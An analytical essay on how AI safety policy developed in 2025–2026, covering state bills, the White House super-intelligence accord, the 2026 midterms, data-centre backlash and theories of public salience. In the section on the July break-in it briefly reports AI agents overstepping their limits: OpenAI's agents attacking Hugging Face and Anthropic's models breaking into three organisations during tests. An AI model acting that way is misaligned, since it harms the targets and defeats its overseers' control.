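The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023, before the extinction statement, so the statement can't explain that decision. It may have influenced Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, to hold an international summit on AI safety, which he announced about a week after the statement. But he also wanted Britain to lead in the field, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding declaration that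 AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak had said a week earlier that he would not rush to regulate. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

The organisations that governments founded that autumn outlasted the American order, as Peters and Hogwood's history of federal agencies would suggest. Britain still has its testing institute. The American one survived under Trump, who renamed it twice, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Democrats in Congress will ask how the center's mission has changed and how recent leadership and staff changes have affected its capacity and independence.

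### A veto and a 99 to 1 vote

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Hollywood actors and leading computer scientists campaigned for the bill, and the legislature passed it easily in August 2024.

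OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version. Polls for groups that supported the bill found large majorities in favour, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found more opponents than supporters. Most voters therefore probably had no firm view. Governor Gavin Newsom could veto the bill at little political risk.

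After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't make them liable for the harm their models cause. Anthropic endorsed it. According to Pew, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2024 and 2025, so the bill had changed far more than public opinion had. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had insisted on bringing closer to California's law.

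The July 2025 vote on state AI laws is a better example of companies losing. Several large technology companies had lobbied for a ten-year ban on these laws, and the House had passed the ban by a single vote as part of Trump's budget bill. Few people seem to have paid attention to the ban at the time. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in it.

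The 99 to 1 vote to remove the ban exaggerates the opposition to it, because Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted for removal once he was clearly going to lose. State officials had done much to defeat the ban, including 17 Republican governors and 40 attorneys general who wrote to Congress to defend their power to make and enforce laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove it, represented Tennessee, which had recently protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She also worried about the ban's effect on children's safety laws. Public support made it easier to vote against the ban, but states' interests better explain why so many Republicans objected to their own party's proposal.

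In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) lists the order among the measures still in force.

Congress passed one AI-related law in 2025, the Take It Down Act. It made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Teenage victims had told their stories to reporters and senators, and Melania Trump campaigned for the bill. The harm was easy to understand, and the law put no limit on how companies develop advanced AI.

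### Illinois acted before the break-in

Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. The law also made Illinois the first state to require a yearly audit by an outside firm. Most duties begin in 2028, but a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk starts in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

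Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI accountability bill on 6 July 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The legislature had passed the bill in May, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

Earlier incidents may have helped Illinois pass its AI law. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. But politicians often cite recent events to support bills they already wanted, and Illinois copied most of its law from California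 and New York, whose legislators had acted in 2025.

Company support is a strong rival explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, and an OpenAI representative told a Senate committee in April that similar laws in Illinois, California and New York could become a national standard in practice. A company that sells in all three states can follow matching laws much more easily than different ones. Amendments also made the bill easier to accept by delaying most of it until 2028 and ruling out lawsuits by private citizens.

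But companies didn't get everything they wanted. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, objected to the bill's audits because auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Legislators kept the audits, which Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, had argued for. State officials also had their own motives. Pritzker, a Democrat running for re-election, used the signing to accuse Trump and many members of Congress of being captive to the industry.

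Large developers and safety campaigners both supported the RAISE Act, so legislators risked little by voting for it. SB 1047, vetoed only 15 months earlier, had lacked that agreement. Two bills from different states are a small sample, but they suggest that a bill's fate depends more on companies' attitude to its content than on how much coverage it gets.

### From the break-in to the accord

Two focusing events became public in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up badly.

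On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House to discuss rules for the most advanced models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Trump had already ordered officials in June to develop a voluntary framework with companies of this kind, as Jones Walker notes. The break-in may well have made the meeting more urgent, but it doesn't explain why the White House chose a voluntary approach.

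Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and on 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Coxon's resignation appears to have influenced senators. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that it was a main motive for a bipartisan safety bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Semafor's unnamed sources knew about the negotiations but may have preferred a dramatic explanation. Still, few other reports link an event to a particular bill so directly.

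Members of Congress were interested in such bills before the break-in. In June, Jay Obernolte, a House Republican, had introduced a bill to make developers manage the risks of their most advanced models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis (2026) highlights five in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus on any of the bills and that the president still opposed regulation. In the Senate's last week before the election, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity bills as the only AI legislation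 that could plausibly pass.

Inquiries were easier to start because they need no majority. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one into OpenAI over the break-in. The top Democrats on several House committees asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The companies could refuse, whereas the 72-hour deadline in Illinois will be law. At the end of the month an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

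California's AI laws of September 2026 also came after the break-in, but that timing is weak evidence that it caused them. In even-numbered years, the legislature finishes at the end of August and the governor has until 30 September to sign or veto its last bills. Members normally have to introduce bills by February. The incidents could have affected late amendments or won some votes, but most of these proposals must have existed months before the incidents became known.

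### A voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

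Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all this. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, carried by WSVN, that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

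The accord's wording is the best evidence that the incidents mattered. Companies are to ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which nearly describes what had happened to Hugging Face. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, makes the same connection. Public concern also seems to have contributed. The Associated Press described the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears, and Trump wanted to calm local opposition to data centres, with the midterm elections five weeks away.

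Neither fear nor the incidents made him support a binding rule. On the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI and said the race with China would have no second place. The companies also had an interest in a voluntary accord, which burdens them less than a law and may make one seem unnecessary. Amodei, who had asked for more, signed but told reporters that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

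Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, but a company that breaks it could still face consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that regulators or private parties could bring a case for deceptive practices, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company misled investors about its commitments. Insurers and customers might also come to treat the four steps as the normal standard of care. These consequences all depend on someone discovering the breach, and the auditors report to the company.

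The same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order puts no duty on companies. But it will distort one measure of government attention, because mentions of "artificial intelligence" in new federal documents will fall suddenly even if officials write about the subject more than ever.

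Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that the announcement followed his meeting with the executives. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). His choice of an intelligence chief suggests that he saw AI at least partly as a matter of national security.

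### Since the election

Official attention has lasted into December, about five months after the break-in, but much of it has moved to other subjects. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, after a campaign in which AI was a prominent issue. They don't take control until January, so the government's actions in November show what a departing Congress and an unchanged White House were willing to do.

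The strongest federal action concerned chips. In late October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that already faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them.

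A binding rule followed the scandal within three weeks, but the break-in had led to no federal safety rule after four months. Officials were probably working on the chip rule before the story broke, because agencies rarely draft one so quickly. They also already had export powers, just as Biden had the Defense Production Act in 2023. No comparable law was written to let a president make AI companies test their models. The difference may therefore be due as much to the powers available as to officials' greater interest in China than in safety.

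Congress might add stricter limits on chip sales to the yearly defence bill, which it nearly always passes. The leaders of both parties in the House support this. Members had drafted several chip bills before the scandal, so they had a proposal ready when it gave them a chance to act. Crowell & Moring report that the Senate also voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a data-centre bill on permits and energy costs, though the bill still needed a final vote. Neither the chip limits nor the data-centre bill would require developers to test their models.

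Members of the House have kept working on AI safety. More than two dozen, from both parties, have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Politico reported that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had drafted with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would require companies to report more kinds of incidents and to submit to audits when they use AI to build better AI. It would also allow states to pass stricter laws. Without Obernolte, the tougher bill could lose the Republican votes it needs.

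Democrats will still need Republican votes in January. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, but most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, and that a comprehensive law may have to wait until after the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident. The new majority can force executives to testify, which would keep AI in the news whether or not any bill passes. Democrats also disagree, with some wanting federal safety standards and others wanting to charter AI companies like banks.

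States may move faster, since Democrats took full control of six more of them. But most legislatures don't meet again until the new year, so November and December are too early to tell whether the incidents will lead to more state laws. The first real test will be whether states that had shown no interest in a law like SB 315 before July introduce a bill for one in early 2027.

The White House has continued with task forces and voluntary commitments. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company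 is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. A board committee should also aim to review the company's compliance by the January date. The White House did not announce a penalty for missing these dates.

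## AI as an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and voters in dozens of places restricted data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in Time the next day, Chow (2026) wrote that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races. Voter polls give this claim some support. More than half of voters said AI and data centres had mattered a good deal to their vote, but hardly anyone called them the most important issue.

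### What voters told pollsters

In CNN's poll of about 79,700 voters, 23 percent called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was crucial or a major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, and CBS News (2026) found a similar share for corruption. Voters could call several issues crucial, so these answers don't show which issue decided anyone's vote.

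Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same 23 and 33 percent from an NBC News exit poll. Both networks were reporting one survey, which the research company SSRS ran for several news organisations, so NBC's figures do not confirm CNN's result. In a statement on its 2025 poll, SSRS (2025) explained that ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC prepare the questionnaire together. Each can publish the results under its own name.

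Pollsters who asked voters for a single issue got very different results. The table combines the shared poll with one cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and one that Mills (2026) reported for Newsweek in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

| Poll | What it measured | Share for AI and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| SSRS, for CNN, NBC and others | Crucial to the vote for Congress | 23% |
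| SSRS, for CNN, NBC and others | Crucial or a major factor | 56% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in the vote for Congress | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% |

The gap resembles the one between concern and salience in earlier polls. In a Gallup ranking, AI and data centres came tenth of 11 issues, ahead only of climate change. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters called data centres a "top issue", but the poll doesn't support this.

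The SSRS question also combined AI with data centres, so voters worried about their electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of advanced AI could both have answered "crucial". The 23 percent therefore doesn't measure concern about advanced AI. On the survey's separate question about AI's effect on society, about six in ten voters said AI would do more to hurt than to help, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). That result is about AI alone, but it doesn't show whether the worry changed anyone's vote.

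The results varied little between states. AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 55 percent of voters in Ohio, 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi, all close to the national figure. Many data centres are being built in Ohio and Texas, and candidates there talked about the issue often. If local construction or campaigning had strongly affected how voters ranked the issue, both states should have stood out more. National news and advertising may have spread the concern to people who had never seen a data centre.

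### How data centres made AI a local matter

Residents can see a data centre from the road. It takes up land, its cooling equipment can be noisy, and it needs a lot of electricity and often water. If the local utility has to build new power lines for it, households may pay part of the cost. Residents have no say in how OpenAI trains a model, but they can ask their county to refuse a building permit for a data centre.

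In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent said they would oppose a data centre in their community. The researchers summarise the reasons people gave in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Environmental harm was the most common, at 28 percent, followed by noise and other damage to the quality of life, at 15 percent. Ten percent cited utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before any massive deployment. Some people may not have mentioned such distrust because they took the question to be about a building, but most of the opposition seems to concern data centres' local effects.

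People can also support AI development without wanting a data centre near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Only 29 percent of them would support a data centre within 10 miles of home, and 40 percent would oppose one. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that voters who expected AI to help society were more open to a nearby data centre than those who expected harm.

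Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia that Mills cites. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine, an outright ban in Ohio and, in Kansas, a ban on one type of battery storage system. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the 40 successful measures were in Ohio. It adds that some measures banned data centres or suspended construction, while others changed zoning rules or only required builders to get approval.

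The Cato Institute favours light regulation and regards data centres as important infrastructure, but its caveat is sound. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the 41 places are not representative of American communities. But opponents would be unlikely to win nearly every contest if residents were evenly divided, and national polls also found that majorities agreed with them. None of the measures was about whether developers should test advanced AI before releasing it.

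### Money on both sides

Two networks of campaign groups spent heavily to influence how Congress regulates AI. Both worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stricter rules. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that would override state laws, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

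Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower total from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which shows that AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate contests. The tracker leaves out races for state office, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

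Leading the Future had 85 percent of its candidates elected, compared with 59 percent for Public First, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won their general elections anyway. Money can matter in a safe seat if it is spent on the primary, because the winner of the dominant party's primary is almost certain to go to Congress. For example, Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her primary in March with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First super PAC. To measure the effect of that money, researchers would need to estimate how she would have done without it.

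A victory is also weak evidence of what voters think of AI if the winner's advertisements never mentioned it. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject. Winners do not always agree with the groups that helped them, either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" on AI. Byron Donalds, whom the group supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

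Leading the Future may still benefit from its spending. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so access to a few legislators could help the group even if most of the politicians it backed want some regulation.

### The Bores primary

The two networks' largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, lost the primary after Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

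Leading the Future could claim to have kept the legislator who wrote a major AI law out of Congress, and other legislators may have taken that as a warning. But Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Bores's side lost despite spending almost twice as much, which suggests that money did not decide the race. Local endorsements, name recognition and the candidates' other positions could have mattered more.

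Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. According to NDTV Profit, the group's part in the defeat mobilised advocates of AI safety, and many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations. He had given $25 million earlier in the year and backed out of giving another $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder of the group's super PAC, said he would not donate again.

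### The South Carolina Senate race

Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in South Carolina, even though Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. In her advertisements, Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data centre than about living costs.

Reports of how much the AI industry spent on Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. NDTV Profit attributes more than $4.1 million to Leading the Future's network, while Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports $4.5 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, give $4.8 million, which includes spending by both arms of Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. The lower figures may leave out one of these groups or some of the last spending before the vote. Newsweek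 says Graham took in the money, but super PACs pay for their own campaigning and are not allowed to give money to candidates.

Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". It is hard to conclude even that much from one race. Building the Future entered in the final weeks because Graham's seat already looked at risk, and she might have lost by more without its money. Democrats were also making gains across the country, and Andrews campaigned on other issues too, including children's online safety and phone-free schools. Still, an 18-point Republican advantage is a lot to lose, and Andrews evidently thought data centres were a good issue to attack Graham on.

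### Did voters punish the industry's supporters?

Newsweek had rated every sitting member of Congress on AI policy from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats were boosters, and concluded that the members most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that 13 of the 15 defeated Republicans were boosters, because Newsweek did not say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Suppose, using invented totals, that 200 House Republicans ran for re-election and 173 of them were boosters. Then 7.5 percent of boosters and 7.4 percent of the others would have lost, so support for AI would have made no apparent difference. If only 100 of the 200 were boosters, 13 percent of boosters would have lost compared with 2 percent of the others,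 and Newsweek's claim would look much stronger.

Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres in Newsweek's ratings and Democrats 1.97, which suggests that support for data centres was common among Republicans. The parties were close on the other four subjects, including safety and regulation. In a bad year for Republicans, a list of defeated members was therefore bound to include many who favoured data centres. In its Senate count, the article also wrongly described two boosters among five defeated Republicans as 60 percent. That figure is correct only if Graham counts as a third booster because of the money spent on her.

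Voters had many reasons besides AI to turn against Republicans. About four in ten said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*. CBS News attributed the Democrats' victory to inflation, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran, and did not mention AI. Republicans in closely divided districts were the most vulnerable to this swing, whatever their views on data centres. A fair test of whether those views affected the results would compare Republicans who supported data centres with Republicans who were sceptical of them, in districts Trump had won by similar margins in 2024.

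The losses of Republicans backed by the AI groups also suggest that party mattered more than AI policy. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for being friendly to the industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Similarly, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", lost even though he announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the halt existed in name only, so voters may not have believed him.

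The survey in The Conversation comes closer to testing the claim, though it looks at voters rather than candidates. Among people who opposed data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, so the link is less likely to merely reflect Democrats' greater dislike of data centres. But the researchers asked about data centres and voting plans at the same time, in August. Some people may have decided to vote Democratic because they disliked Trump and then adopted their candidate's view of data centres.

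CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, yet they still mostly voted for Republican candidates. The issue could still have decided close races. A party that would otherwise lose by 50.5 to 49.5 percent wins if slightly more than one voter in 200 switches to it.

Politicians acted as if the issue could lose them votes. Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek, more than the reported totals for Public First and Leading the Future combined. In Ohio, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Senator Jon Husted, who lost to Sherrod Brown. Campaign professionals can be wrong, but they had private polls and a strong interest in judging the issue correctly. Their advertisements may also have created some of the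 concern that voters reported on election day.

### Claims of a mandate

Several groups quickly interpreted the results as a public mandate. Carson called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted the new House majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. According to the Cato Institute, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local ballot measures when he called for a national ban on data centres.

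The measures are good evidence that the people who voted on them wanted restrictions where they live. Sanders's conclusion goes further than that evidence, since a person can reject a data centre next to her house and be happy for another state to have it. Campaigners also used polls to claim more than the polls measured. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a survey for Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. The survey shows which party these voters preferred on one issue, and Climate Power, which campaigns on that issue, chose to publicise it.

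A mandate for rules on advanced AI is harder to find in the results, though some winners campaigned on the subject. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, had called AI the most important issue and proposed a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law, won House seats. Their victories show that a candidate can support strict rules and win, at least in a good year for Democrats. El-Sayed also tied AI to jobs and living costs, so his voters may not have been thinking about superintelligence.

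The Cygnal poll suggests that voters would accept regulation even though few had voted for it. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in Newsweek that the voters he heard from felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about one specific thing AI had done. Such voters might welcome a safety law, a limit on data centres or help for workers who lose their jobs.

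Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the slogan "beat China" had failed where it needed to work. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the people who elected the new majority as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. A Democrat who says they voted for her AI bill is therefore probably wrong about most of them, but she may still persuade colleagues who fear losing their seats. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters' views on AI much more than the industry's spending.

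## Whether public awareness decides how advanced AI is governed

People who say that public awareness decides how governments treat advanced AI may mean one of three things. Awareness could be necessary, so that governments never adopt strong rules without it. It could be sufficient, so that strong rules always follow once people are aware. Or it could be the deciding factor when other conditions are equal, so that with the same proposals, legal powers and lobbying, whether rules pass depends on public awareness.

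A single strong rule that passed while the public paid no attention would disprove the claim that public awareness is necessary for strong rules. The claim that awareness is sufficient would be false if even one aware and worried public got no such rule. Both cases could be compatible with the claim that awareness tips the outcome, and testing that claim requires comparing similar bills or countries.

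Here, a strong rule means a binding limit on how companies develop or release advanced AI. Awareness can mean that people have heard of AI's dangers, worry about them, or care enough about them to change their vote (salience). Most Americans already say they are worried, so campaigners who want more awareness mostly need to increase salience.

### Who makes which claim

Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to claiming that public awareness is necessary, writing that effective governance of AI "requires public engagement". They cite films and movements that made an issue more salient, and research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. This evidence shows that campaigns can work, but not that governments never act without them.

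Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute in Berkeley, want an enforced international halt to the development of superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask readers to contact their representatives and to protest. But they think it is most important to convince heads of government. They argue that the nuclear powers avoided war partly because their leaders understood that they too would suffer from it.

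ControlAI, a non-profit based in London, focuses on legislators. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, published in 2025, it briefs politicians and officials one by one about the risk of extinction and asks them for laws, while members of the public write to their representatives. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its campaign. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, relies more on protests, though it also lobbies. Both groups act as if pressure could sway undecided politicians.

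The Future of Life Institute claims that public support matters for legitimacy as well as influence. Its October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and there is "strong public buy-in". On this view, the public should have a veto, whether or not it has one now. Someone could agree with that and still expect experts and diplomats to bring about the ban.

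Others prefer to work through officials and experts. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, recommends jobs in government and policy research as a way to reduce the risks of AI. This advice assumes that well-placed people can improve policy without a mass movement, though it doesn't rule one out. The journalists Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon went further in a 2021 essay on what they called "Secret Congress", arguing that the two American parties cooperate most easily on issues the public isn't watching. None of the campaign groups relies on awareness alone, since each also proposes policies and lobbies politicians.

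### Quiet politics

The case for public awareness starts with competition between companies and between countries, which Rendall and colleagues warn could become a race to the bottom in both regulation and safety practices. If they are right, someone who isn't competing has to impose restraint. Officials could do that on expert advice, so the case also depends on the premise that, without public pressure, officials tend to give companies what they want.

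The best-known support for that premise is *Quiet politics and business power* (Culpepper, 2011), which compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, where one company buys another against its managers' wishes. The rules can decide whether thousands of people keep their jobs, yet the public rarely pays attention to them. Political parties and legislatures mostly stayed out of the issue too, and organised managers made the rules. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of the same book, summarised the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

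When few people are following a technical subject, a politician gains no votes by mastering it, so she defers to those who know it. Many of them work for the companies concerned, and some sit on the expert committees that draft the rules. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that voters, who follow issues through the media, influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. Since the public can follow only a few issues at once, most rules for business get little public attention.

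Research on lobbying in the European Union fits this account. *When and why does business lose*, which covers the positions of more than a thousand organisations on 70 laws proposed between 2008 and 2010, found that business did worse overall than citizen groups. Business protected its interests better when there was little conflict between interest groups or the European Parliament had a limited role. Public defeats are a poor measure of an industry's power, according to Good Authority, because companies have the resources to pursue many small issues, while citizen groups have to save theirs for the biggest fights. For example, an AI company could lose a vote on compulsory audits and still get its way later on what the auditors may inspect.

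Business can still win when an issue gets public attention. Culpepper describes two Swiss popular votes. Voters approved limits on executive pay that business had opposed, but they rejected an inheritance tax after business associations persuaded many of them that it would put small and medium-sized companies out of business. American AI companies could similarly argue that regulation would hurt start-ups or help China. But they are less united than the managers in Culpepper's takeover study, since Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing sides in the midterms. This division may reduce the industry's influence even if nobody outside it is paying attention.

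### Whether opinion changes policy

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published what became the most famous evidence that ordinary Americans have little influence on policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked people whether they favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then tested how well three things predicted the outcome: support among people with a median income (C), support among affluent people at the 90th income percentile (E), and the balance of powerful interest groups for and against (G). In simplified form, their model was:

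change = α + β₁C + β₂E + β₃G + e

Here α is a constant, and e stands for everything the model leaves out. Each β measures how much more likely a change becomes as one group's support grows while the other two stay the same.

| Whose support | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Median-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
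| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

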